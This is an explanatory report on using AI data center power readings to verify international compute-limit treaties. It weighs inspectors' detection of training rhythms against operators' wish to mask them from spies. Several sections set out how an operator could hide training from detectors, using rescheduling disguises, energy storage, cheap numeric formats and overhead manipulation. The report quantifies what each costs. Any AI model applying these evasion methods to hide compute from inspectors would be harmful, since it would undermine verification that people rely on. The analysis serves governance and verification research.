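# The conflict between masking AI data center power signatures for security and exposing them for treaty verification

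## Why the same electrical signal matters to spies and to inspectors

The power signature of an AI data center is the pattern of its electricity use over time. An observer can often tell from this pattern whether the site is training a new AI model and, less precisely, how much computing it is doing. The operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the data center, would like to hide the pattern from foreign intelligence services. But governments that agreed to limit AI computing would have to check each other's compliance, and their inspectors would want to be able to read the pattern. Masking is any measure that makes the power signature less informative to an observer, whatever its purpose. A battery installed to reduce strain on the local grid masks the signature just as well as one installed for security.

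### Training, inference and a rhythm of about one second

A large AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights by repeatedly running the model on batches of data, measuring how far its outputs are from the target, and adjusting the weights slightly. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. Both run on the same kinds of chip, often in the same buildings, so a site's appearance reveals little about which one is happening inside.

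Power draw also reveals the rhythm of a large training run. The work is split across thousands of chips, which must pool their results before the weights can change. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe the resulting cycle. The chips draw close to full power while they calculate. The draw then falls while they exchange results over the network, because much of their arithmetic hardware is waiting. Each cycle, or iteration, takes about a second, and the repeating rise and fall is the iteration cadence. The chips stay synchronized because every iteration waits for the slowest chip.

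The signal is so large because the chips work in sync. Suppose 100,000 chips each draw 300 watts less while they exchange results. If they all dip together, the site's draw falls by 30 megawatts (MW). If each chip dipped independently, the fluctuations would mostly cancel and the total would vary by roughly 0.1 MW, because the combined fluctuation of independent loads grows only with the square root of their number.

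Inference is closer to the second case. Users send requests at irregular times, the serving software adds and drops requests at every step, and each new prompt causes a short burst of heavy computation. Kimpson and colleagues therefore model inference power as noisy, in places noisier than training, but without a regular cycle. They built this inference model themselves and chose its amplitudes, whereas their figures for training come from an earlier model that Ko and Zhu built to study how AI training affects grid stability.

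Take a site that devotes itself to one training run. Its AI load peaks at 100 MW, falls by about 30 MW in each exchange phase, repeats once a second and spends 65% of each cycle at the peak. With *t* as the seconds since the current iteration began, the load is

- 100 MW for 0 ≤ *t* < 0.65
- 70 MW for 0.65 ≤ *t* < 1

and the average is 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 70 = 89.5 MW.

The shape sits inside the ranges that Kimpson and colleagues use: 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second, 55–80% of each cycle at the high level, and an average drop of 30% of peak. The size is only a convenient round number. Their figures describe a single accelerator board, and scaling them up to 100 MW assumes that one job dominates the site. The square edges are also a simplification. In a real run the rhythm varies, because an overheating chip or a congested link can slow everything down for tens of seconds to hours. Cooling and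 other overhead add to the meter reading at the site boundary, but a constant addition raises the whole curve without changing its rhythm.

The average of 89.5 MW is evidence of how much computing the site does, while the one-second rhythm is evidence of what kind. An ordinary electricity meter that reports once an hour would record 89.5 megawatt-hours each hour, and a busy inference site could produce the same figure. To detect the training run, someone has to measure the power more than once a second.

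### What the operator fears and what the inspector needs

People who protect secrets have long worried about side channels, which are physical traces, such as radio emissions or power draw, that can reveal to an outsider what a machine is doing. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, list side-channel attacks among the techniques that defenders neglect. They think today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against these attacks, and note that proprietary chip designs make the weakness hard for independent researchers to study. The targets they mention are secrets such as encryption keys, and extracting those would require much finer measurements than a sensor on a site's supply cable can provide.

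A rival who could read the electrical signal on a data center's power cable might learn when a training run starts and stops and roughly how much computing it uses. The signal's rhythm also varies with the size of the model, the network and the hardware, so a patient analyst might narrow those down as well. An operator preparing for Security Level 5 (SL5), the level of protection meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, therefore has reason to keep any usable signal from leaving the site.

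The inspector, which may be a rival state or an international body, checks compliance with a limit. It may suspect the host state, the government on whose territory the data center stands. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagine the United States and China checking each other, with governments deeply involved in AI development and well-resourced states doing the cheating. Under those assumptions, an inspector cannot simply trust the operator's records, because the operator and the host state may well be working together to hide a violation.

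This is where electricity becomes attractive. Software logs and security features inside the chips depend on hardware that the operator controls, and interviews depend on the operator's staff. An off-chip meter, a sensor on a power cable or feed, depends on neither. Kimpson and colleagues point out that an inspector could clamp one onto the input cable of an existing site and secure it against tampering. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count analog sensors such as power meters as one of six largely independent layers of checking, alongside chip features, taps on the network between chips, whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. (Mauricio Baker worked on both papers, so they are not quite separate votes for the idea.)

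In Baker and colleagues' scheme, power readings serve mainly as a check on the total computing declared. The operator declares what its chips did, trusted machines re-run a sample of that work to test the claims, and the power readings show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the site performed, with any excess needing an explanation. Kimpson and colleagues add a more direct use, which is to look for the training rhythm at a site that claims to run only inference, and they report good results on simulated data. Two years earlier, Scher and Thiergart were less hopeful. They thought it would be difficult to classify a site's work from measures like power consumption when the adversary is a state, but perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn what each kind of work looks like.

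The operator wants to keep information from leaking through the power cable, but the inspector needs accurate readings from it. This is worse than an ordinary clash between secrecy and oversight because the spy and the inspector can work for the same government. If China and the United States inspected each other's data centers, each would be admitting instruments on behalf of the rival its operators are defending against. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information, and they want both sides to vet and constrain any sensor before it is installed.

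### Compute limits in December 2026

A compute limit is an agreed cap on the amount or kind of AI computation. The most familiar kind caps the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, that may go into training one model. Scher and Thiergart treat this as a stand-in for what states would really like to restrict, which is dangerous AI. Nobody yet knows how to define dangerous AI well enough to inspect for it, but the size of a training run is sometimes a fair proxy. Inspectors can also check it with arithmetic. If the operator can account for most of its chip-hours, and too few remain for a forbidden run, it has shown that the site kept to the limit.

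No binding international compute limit exists. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have talked about AI several times this autumn without announcing one. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that at their November meeting in Shenzhen they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but it mentions no cap on computing. A power meter could not check whether either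 country keeps that agreement. In the same week, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, has published the most detailed proposal for a hard limit on AI training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and co-authors (2026) propose a treaty that relies on tracking chips and verifying how they are used. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Under the thresholds in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), training runs above 10²² FLOP would require monitoring, post-training (the further training of an existing model) would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP, and all training would be illegal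 above 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is low for a large site. At about a kilowatt per chip, the 100 MW site could hold around 100,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chip that MIRI uses as its unit of computing capacity. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in a real training run, so the site could perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, it would pass the threshold for monitoring in about four minutes and the threshold for the outright ban in about seven hours. Newer chips would reach both thresholds sooner.

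The draft would also cover clusters of as few as 16 H100-equivalents, which together draw about as much power as half a dozen household ovens. Scher and Thiergart explain that a treaty might have to cover small sites because a state cheating on a ban would probably spread a training run over many modest data centers and avoid the conspicuous ones. The question of who may read the meter would then arise at thousands of buildings, many with no foreign spies nearby.

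The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published an ambitious plan for an international slowdown, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and has since turned to steps that the United States could take alone. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) hope to widen these steps into international coordination later. The most concrete proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would cap the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. In its example, a company that spends 64% of its compute this way is capped at 15%. Larsen and Dean estimate very roughly that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the start of rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. Companies would log every job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, and independent auditors would check them.

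A power meter is less suited to a cap of this kind than to MIRI's, because research to make a model safer and research to make it stronger can involve the same calculations on the same chips, which would produce the same pattern of power use. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes a problem central to nearly every such scheme, which is that a company can follow the rules on the computers its auditors see and break them on others. A meter could help with this by measuring total power at a known site, which makes it harder to hide part of the site, but it wouldn't help with a site that nobody has found.

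Demand for such tools has grown inside the industry. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July that employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development if necessary. Amodo, an engineering firm that develops verification hardware and so has a commercial interest in the answer, replied with examples of claims that outsiders might check. One of them, in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, is that a given set of chips runs only inference and no training, and a power meter is close to ideal for checking this.

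The voluntary commitments made so far are different. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers two weeks absurdly short. A waiting period of any length restricts which model does which work, and power readings do not show that.

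American and Chinese researchers have begun to work together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) find that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing. There is therefore still time to decide how power meters at foreign data centers should work before they have to be installed.

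### Who holds the meter

Hiding the power signal from spies does not have to hide it equally from inspectors, because the two can measure it at different places. Electricity flows from the grid through the site's own equipment to the racks of chips, and a battery or capacitor bank along that path smooths the load only for those who measure on the grid side of it. In the example, an outsider tapping the line on the grid side might see a steady 89.5 MW, while a meter between the storage and the chips would still register the full swing from 100 MW to 70 MW and back.

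Whether a meter behind the mask helps depends on who owns it and what data it sends out. A foreign inspector cannot rely on a meter the operator owns. A meter owned by the inspector restores the evidence, but it also places a rival's instrument inside the site, past the mask meant to keep rivals out. Much of the technical work concerns a trusted meter whose readings the operator cannot falsify and from which the inspector cannot extract more information than the two sides agreed to share.

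The question is whether some combination of meters, masking and rules could let an inspector establish that a site like this one respects a compute limit, while keeping a spy on the same cable, who may work for the same government as the inspector, from learning anything useful. If no such combination exists, either security or verification has to give way, and the operator, the host state and the inspector each have a reason to want to decide which.

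## What inspectors can learn from power readings

An inspector with a power meter wants to know what kind of work a site did and how much. Recent experiments suggest that the fast rhythm of training indicates the kind of work much more reliably than total energy indicates the amount.

The size of a load alone does little to identify an AI site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, points out that a steady draw of 10 MW is not enough, since by one estimate between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than that. Smaller steady loads could also come from hospitals, hotels or cold-storage warehouses. The methods below therefore assume that the inspector already knows about the site and has a meter on it.

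### Following the training rhythm

A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's fluctuation happens at each frequency. A perfectly regular one-second cycle would appear as a tall, narrow spike at 1 hertz (Hz), or one cycle per second, which an inspector could look for. Real runs are less regular, since even the daily change in temperature shifts a run's speed by 1–2%, and faulty hardware can shift it far more. As the speed varies, the spike spreads across neighboring frequencies and becomes hard to distinguish from the background.

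Kimpson and colleagues get around this by taking many short spectra and following the line from one to the next. Their detector handles five minutes of readings at a time, in four steps:

1. Cut the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and compute a spectrum for each. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies that lie 1/16 Hz apart, which gives 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, the band in which the detector searches for training.
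2. In each frame, divide the power at each frequency by the median across the band and take the natural logarithm. A frequency at the median scores 0, and one with 7.4 times the median power scores 2.
3. Choose one frequency in each frame, so that the choices form a path through the five minutes. Add up the scores along the path and subtract 1 for every 1/16 Hz that the path moves between frames.
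4. Find the path with the highest total and divide that total by 36. The result, *V*, is the score of the whole recording.

The penalty in the third step is mainly what separates a drifting line from chance peaks. A strong line that drifts adds enough to the score in each frame to outweigh the penalties for its moves, whereas a path that hops between chance peaks loses much of its score to them. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best of the 23³⁶ possible paths without trying them all, because only the best path to each frequency in one frame can be part of the best path through the next. Engineers first used this kind of tracking in passive sonar, and astronomers now use it to search for gravitational waves.

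Every recording has a best path, even one of pure inference, so the detector needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set it at about 0.91, the score that only 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run exceed. An example inference recording in their paper scores 0.73.

With that threshold, the tracker detected every simulated training run when the cadence was steady or wandered by up to 0.4 Hz. It detected 96% when the cadence wandered by 1.5 Hz, which is more than the width of the search band. A conventional test that looks for a spike at one fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 59% once the cadence wandered by 0.1 Hz, so the method is usable because it follows the line as it moves. Each simulated site ran one large job, either training or inference, that took 90% of the peak power. Eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest and added some clutter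 to the signal.

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a fully compliant site would set off nearly three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. An inspector would have to combine evidence from many recordings before accusing anyone.

### The slowest meter that works

The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection in the simulations fell to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second cut detection to 32%, even when the meter reported 20 times a second.

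At the 100 MW site from the previous section, a one-second average always covers one whole cycle, so every reading is 89.5 MW and the rhythm disappears. A half-second average can fall entirely within the high phase and read 100 MW, or cover the whole low phase plus 0.15 seconds of the high phase and read 79 MW. This swing is smaller than the real one but still visible.

Two readings a second is the bare minimum, and it is enough only because of aliasing. A meter can accurately record only cycles slower than half its sampling rate, which here is 1 Hz. A run that cycles 1.2 times a second appears as a false rhythm of 0.8 Hz, which the tracker detects just as easily. A meter with a sharp anti-aliasing filter would filter out the signals of these faster runs, so it would have to sample about 3.4 times a second to cover the whole search band.

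The filtered meter is probably worth the extra cost. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of how engineers model these loads, describes an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz that the utility Dominion observed for about two hours, coming from an area dense with data centers. A meter taking two unfiltered snapshots a second would record it as a false rhythm of about 0.7 Hz, in the middle of the band where the inspector looks for signs of training.

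Both meters are modest equipment, but their precision hardly matters because the simulated inference load fluctuates far more than the meter noise within the search band. The electrical equipment between the chips and the meter matters more. If it suppresses half of the fluctuation near the cadence, detection barely changes, but if it suppresses 90–100% at 1.0–1.2 Hz, detection drops to between 45% and 63%. Batteries or capacitors between the chips and the grid could flatten the load completely, but Kimpson and colleagues did not model them.

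### From simulated sites to real ones

The main weakness of these facility results is that they all come from simulated power traces. The training part of the simulation has some basis in measurements. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, took its parameters from published descriptions of data center and chip power, and found that the results resembled public traces and matched what data center engineers told them. They could not check the match numerically because companies keep facility measurements private. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports the same obstacle.

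Published work by grid engineers suggests that the training signal at a real site may be stronger than in the simulation. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to smooth these swings, puts the drop at 80–95% of the load in large clusters of modern chips, compared with the 30% that Kimpson and colleagues assume. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) includes a power trace from a real training run, in which slow swings dominate but faster fluctuations are also present. The paper predicts smaller swings from inference because fewer servers work in step.

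Some training runs cycle too slowly for the tracker, whose search band starts at 0.3 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measured power swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds, and a run with a ten-second iteration has a cadence of only 0.1 Hz. Inspectors could extend the search to lower frequencies, but they would need frames longer than 16 seconds to tell such slow cycles apart, and therefore longer recordings. The 96% figure applies only to runs whose cadence lies inside the band and whose chips work in step.

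The inference side of the simulation is less well supported. Ko and Zhu left inference out, arguing that it is small and runs on separate low-power equipment. That may be reasonable for studying the grid, but it doesn't help an inspector. Kimpson and colleagues instead built a noisy version of inference, which should be harder to tell from training than real inference is, but nobody has compared it with measurements from a working site.

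### Other loads with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a regular cycle, but loads other than training can produce one too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads, including a repeating scientific calculation, a power controller that switches up and down, and inference requests that arrive in regular bursts. They tested all five on three classifiers that used many more features of the trace than the tracker does and had perfectly separated ordinary training from ordinary inference. Each classifier labeled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training.

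No analysis can distinguish two loads that produce the same power trace, so a better classifier would not fix this. At least one source of confusion is the hardware itself. On a single A100, an older NVIDIA data-center chip, the card's own power management produced a spectral line that wandered between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. That line should fade at a large site because thousands of controllers are not synchronized, but a badly tuned cooling or power system could produce a stronger one.

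Gravitational-wave astronomers have the same trouble with their instruments, so they keep lists of known noise frequencies to ignore. Inspectors could make such a list for each site, but they would need access to the site's hardware, and an operator who had seen the list would know which frequencies the inspectors ignore.

An alarm is therefore a reason to ask questions, not proof. At a site that has declared only inference, the questions would be fairly simple, because few innocent loads there should cycle like a large training run. They would be much harder at a site that may legally run small training jobs, because the tracker would pick up those jobs too, and the height of a line does not show how large the run is.

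### Recordings from single chips

The studies that use real recordings put the sensor much closer to the computation. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200, a modern data-center chip, and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier first separates AI work from other work, then separates training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

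The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, the last part of each training step, in which the chip adjusts the model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp think the chip's memory speed limits the update, so the current dips briefly and its fluctuations shift to lower frequencies. Inference has no such dip because it never changes the weights. Most of the useful signal lies below 20,000 Hz, and cutting the sampling rate 256-fold lowered accuracy only to about 95%.

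That reduced rate is still about 19,000 times faster than the slowest facility meter that works, and the signal would be lost before it reached such a meter. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, the chips' power supplies prevent a whole facility's draw from changing in less than roughly 50 milliseconds. Nor can measurements of a lone chip confirm the facility results, because a lone chip never pauses to exchange data with others. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, the chip drew about 370 watts, and the cadence changed that by only a few watts. The recordings show that training leaves a physical trace at the chip, and the simulation predicts a different trace at the cable, but nobody has yet published a measurement of both at once.

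The 97% also has a narrow scope because the inference in these recordings consists only of reading prompts, while a commercial chatbot spends much of its time generating text.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters that NVIDIA chips already report instead of a probe. They read nine of these counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory in use and data traffic. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. One reading a second is enough here because the classifier has eight other signals besides power. It also worked on new hardware, with accuracy above 99% on each chip model after learning only from the other eight.

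But the operator's own software reads those counters, so an operator could report invented numbers or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if the hardware protects the counters from tampering and signs the readings. Kimpson and colleagues, writing later in the year, say such protections do not yet exist. Until they do, the counters are more useful to a cloud company monitoring its customers than to an inspector monitoring a state.

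These classifiers learn from examples of both training and other work. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* instead fitted a model only to power readings from training runs of the Llama language models. The model recognized training of the rival Qwen models as similar and inference as less so. Scher and Thiergart had proposed the reverse, which seems to suit inspectors better. Their classifier would learn what the permitted work looks like and flag anything else. To avoid being flagged, the operator would then have to imitate one particular job, which should be harder than merely looking unlike training.

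*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported the first test of this idea in late November, using 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200. The detector learned only from idle time and two kinds of inference. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

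These are the best detection figures anyone has reported, but they depend on a clean reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, an error that is inconvenient but easy to notice. If training contaminates the reference, the detector can miss later training without raising any alarms. Kimpson suggests occasionally testing the detector on known training, although some contaminated references pass this test too. The tests used a tiny model (168 million parameters), and no one tried to disguise training specifically to evade this detector.

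Probes on individual chips also scale badly. A 100 MW site might hold 100,000 chips and would need a probe on each one, or at least on a random sample that the operator could not predict. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A single meter on the supply cable reveals less about each chip but is much easier to install, guard and interpret.

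### What it costs to hide a training run

An operator who knows how the detectors work can reschedule a training run to make it look like something else. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight such strategies against their facility tracker, using 46 settings. The tracker still caught at least 95% of runs at 43 of the 46 settings. The strongest strategy hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings.

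Large training runs last much longer than five minutes, so inspectors can combine evidence from many recordings. For each recording, Kimpson and colleagues calculate *p*, the share of training-free recordings that score at least as high, and convert it into a factor of 1/(2√*p*). They multiply the factors together as the day goes on and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An unremarkable recording with *p* = 0.5 shrinks the product by about 30%, while one with *p* = 0.01 multiplies it by five, so five such recordings in a row are enough to raise the alarm. As long as the recordings are independent, a compliant site has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever setting off the alarm, no matter how long the inspector watches.

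Against the strongest hiding strategy, this test detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% would have gone undetected however long the inspector watched, because on average their recordings added no evidence. Kimpson and colleagues also trained a small language model with and without this disguise, and the disguised run needed 93% more compute to become as good as the undisguised one. Another strategy needed 267% more compute, and the test detected every run that used it within six hours.

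How reassuring this is depends on the treaty's compute limit. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training outright at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run of that size takes about seven hours at the 100 MW site. With 93% more compute, it takes a little over 13 hours. The 87% chance of detection is based on a full day of readings, so the operator could finish well before then, and the chance of catching the run would be between 75% and 87%. A run that lasts for months gives the inspector as much time as the test can use, and nearly doubling its compute would be a much greater burden on the operator.

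The chip-level studies found a similar pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28–69%. When tested on each disguise after training only on the other three, their detector caught at least 99% of recordings for three disguises and 48–88% for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the power dip during the optimizer update raised the fourth disguise's rate to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari assumed a cheater who could study the detector's inner workings. Their improved detector caught 43–87% of the resulting runs when it had not been trained on the trick used, and all of them when it had.

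In each of these studies, the disguises that worked best against the detector required a lot of computing. The figures are still uncertain. The 93% comes from a model of 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading one, and the researchers tried only the strategies they could think of. A government that badly wanted one secret model might also be willing to pay twice the usual price. Energy storage would hide the rhythm in the power readings without slowing the training.

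### Why total energy is a loose limit

An inspector who gives up on identifying the work may still want to know how many operations the site performed. Every operation uses energy, so the site's total energy use should put an upper limit on that number.

Inspectors can estimate the size of a training job from power readings fairly well if the operator is honest. *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, a forum post, estimated the number of operations in 88 simulated training jobs on two older NVIDIA V100 chips. Power readings alone gave a typical error of 12.9%, and a small neural network that also used memory and network traffic reduced it to 10.4%. For jobs designed to fool the estimate, the typical error rose to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimator missed 41% of the work.

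*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers the worst case, in which the operator does everything possible to cheat. The energy used per operation varies, which makes it hard to infer the amount of computation from power draw. Multiplication takes more energy when the numbers are longer, when the data is varied rather than all zeros, and when the supply voltage is higher. On an A100, the measured energy ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a factor of about 25. Most of that range comes from the numeric format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. The operator controls all of these factors, and inspectors can't determine any of them from a meter on the power cable.

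Take a stretch of time in which the operator declares *D* operations and secretly performs another *H*. The meter records a total energy

*E* = *pD* + *qH* + *O*

where *p* is the average cost of a declared operation, *q* is the average cost of a hidden one, and *O* is the overhead, the energy that the machine uses apart from calculation. The inspector knows *E* and, for the sake of argument, trusts that the declared work really took place. Measurements in a laboratory supply only ranges for the rest: *p* lies between *p*₁ and *p*₂, *O* lies between *O*₁ and *O*₂, and *q* is at least *q*₁.

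An honest operator with expensive data and a hot machine could have used as much as *p*₂*D* + *O*₂, so the inspector has no grounds to object to any reading up to that level. A cheater does best by running the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeping the overhead low, and spending the difference on the cheapest hidden operations available. The most that the cheater can hide is then

*H* = [(*p*₂ − *p*₁)*D* + (*O*₂ − *O*₁)] / *q*₁

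To express this as a share of the machine, let *M* be the number of operations of the declared type that the machine could perform in the same time at its rated speed. Write *h* for *D*/*M*, the share of the machine that the declared work occupies, and β for *H*/*M*, the hidden work as a share of capacity. The energy limit becomes

β ≤ *sh* + *b*, where *s* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/*q*₁ and *b* = (*O*₂ − *O*₁)/(*q*₁*M*)

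Hidden work also takes time. The declared work leaves at most a share 1 − *h* of the period free, and if the hidden operations run γ times as fast as the declared ones, then

β ≤ γ(1 − *h*)

More declared work gives the cheater more energy to hide behind but less time to use it in. The worst case for the inspector is the point where the two limits meet, at *h* = (γ − *b*)/(*s* + γ). There the hidden share reaches its maximum,

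β* = γ(*s* + *b*)/(*s* + γ)

For the A100, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the inspector can confirm the declared work used 16-bit numbers, which narrows its cost to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The cheapest hidden operations use 8-bit numbers and cost 0.51 picojoules. The overhead can vary by 41.2 watts. The chip's rated speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and twice that for 8-bit ones, so γ = 2. Then

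- *s* = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 ≈ 2.14
- *b* = 41.2/(0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26
- β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity over one second, or about 131 trillion operations. Honest work of that size could use anywhere from 144 to 287 joules, which leaves 143 joules unexplained, and the uncertain overhead adds another 41. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, those 184 joules could power about 361 trillion hidden operations, or 1.16 times what the chip could do in a full second of 16-bit work. The hidden operations would just fit in the remaining 58% of the second, but only because they are of a faster kind than the declared ones.

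This is an upper bound, and a real cheater would probably fall short of it, because one schedule may not be able to reach all of the favorable extremes at once. To see how much of the gap a cheater could use, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs, one honest and one cheating, that consumed almost the same energy. The best cheating run passed the inspector's test while hiding work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is far too much for a meter that is supposed to catch cheating.

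The ceiling also allows for hidden work that no treaty would need to restrict. Kimpson and colleagues argue that anyone secretly training a leading model would very probably use 16-bit numbers. If the hidden work is also 16-bit, the ceiling drops to 0.66, which may be the fairer figure for a limit on training.

### How other checks tighten the limit

An inspector who knows more than the meter reading can narrow the ranges, which lowers the ceiling. In each row of the table, the inspector also knows everything listed in the rows above it.

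| What the inspector adds | β* | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| The numeric format of the declared work | 1.16 | The declared work really ran, in that format |
| A re-run of the declared work on trusted chips | 0.34 | The trusted chips use nearly the same energy per operation, and the inspector knows the operator's clock speed and memory use |
| A higher minimum cost for hidden work | 0.071 | The hidden work costs at least as much as two measured pieces of a language model |
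| A narrower range for the overhead | 0.059 | The chip is warm and busy throughout |

Most of the improvement depends on conditions that nobody can yet meet. By re-running the declared work, an inspector can learn how much energy it should have used, but only at a particular clock speed, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage and so more energy per operation. If the operator can choose the clock speed freely, re-running the work barely helps and the ceiling stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready method for an outsider to confirm the clock speed. They think an antenna beside the rack might work, since circuits radiate at the frequency at which they switch.

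The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the energy per operation measured on the inspector's chips is within 0.05 picojoules of the operator's. Measurements on four A100s were within 2–3% of each other, which supports the assumption for identical chips. If the two sides used chips from different makers, the ceiling might be nearer 0.54. The two lowest figures assume that useful hidden work uses about five times as much energy per operation as multiplying zeros. That is plausible, but the estimate comes from two versions of one component of one model.

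Everything here describes a single chip, measured by its own energy counter. A meter on a cable would also measure cooling and conversion losses, which would widen the ranges. Nobody has worked out the formula for a site where the operator can divide the work among thousands of chips.

The 100 MW site, with its 100,000 H100s, is rated at about 10²⁰ operations a second. Even if inspectors could limit hidden work to 0.059 of that, the most optimistic figure, a rough calculation shows that the operator could still perform 10²⁴ hidden operations in about two days. That is enough for a run that MIRI's draft would ban outright. Reaching 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the United States briefly required companies to report training runs, would take more than six months. Energy accounting therefore can't enforce a low limit on training, though it could support a high one if all of the other checks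 were in place.

This makes power readings less useful for the main purpose Baker and colleagues give them, which is to confirm that the declared work accounts for all the computing a site performed. Total energy gives only a loose bound on the amount of work unless the inspector already knows a lot about how the chips ran. The fast pattern identifies training well by comparison, at least in simulation and on single chips, and an operator who hides it by rescheduling loses a lot of computing. An inspector limited to one kind of reading should therefore ask for the fast one, although an energy store can flatten it.

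## Masking methods and what each one removes

An operator can mask a power signature with shields, filters, extra computation or stored energy, and each works on a different time scale. The equipment that security agencies have specified for decades removes only fluctuations faster than several thousand cycles a second, so it leaves the one-second rhythm of training in place. Engineers who want to protect the power grid developed most of the methods that remove this rhythm.

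### Shields and filters

A shielded enclosure is a metal box or room around the equipment. Radio waves drive currents in the metal, and these currents cancel most of the wave on the other side. Engineers measure the reduction in decibels (dB). A 20 dB reduction cuts the field strength to a tenth, and a 100 dB reduction cuts it to a hundred-thousandth.

These enclosures work much better against fast signals than slow ones. According to the manufacturer's datasheet, ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), one commercial model reduces magnetic fields by 100 dB at 100,000 Hz, 56 dB at 14,000 Hz and only 20 dB at 1,000 Hz. At 1 Hz it would do very little. Even a perfect enclosure would still need an opening for the power cable, which carries the signature out.

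Operators can put a filter on that cable, usually one that lets slow changes through and diverts fast ones. Manufacturers sell strong versions for TEMPEST, the US government's name for preventing and exploiting unintended signals that leak from equipment. But these filters must pass the mains current, which alternates at 50 or 60 Hz. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) explains that a filter must pass frequencies up to at least ten times that to avoid wasting a lot of power, and that commercial TEMPEST filters typically pass signals into the kilohertz range.

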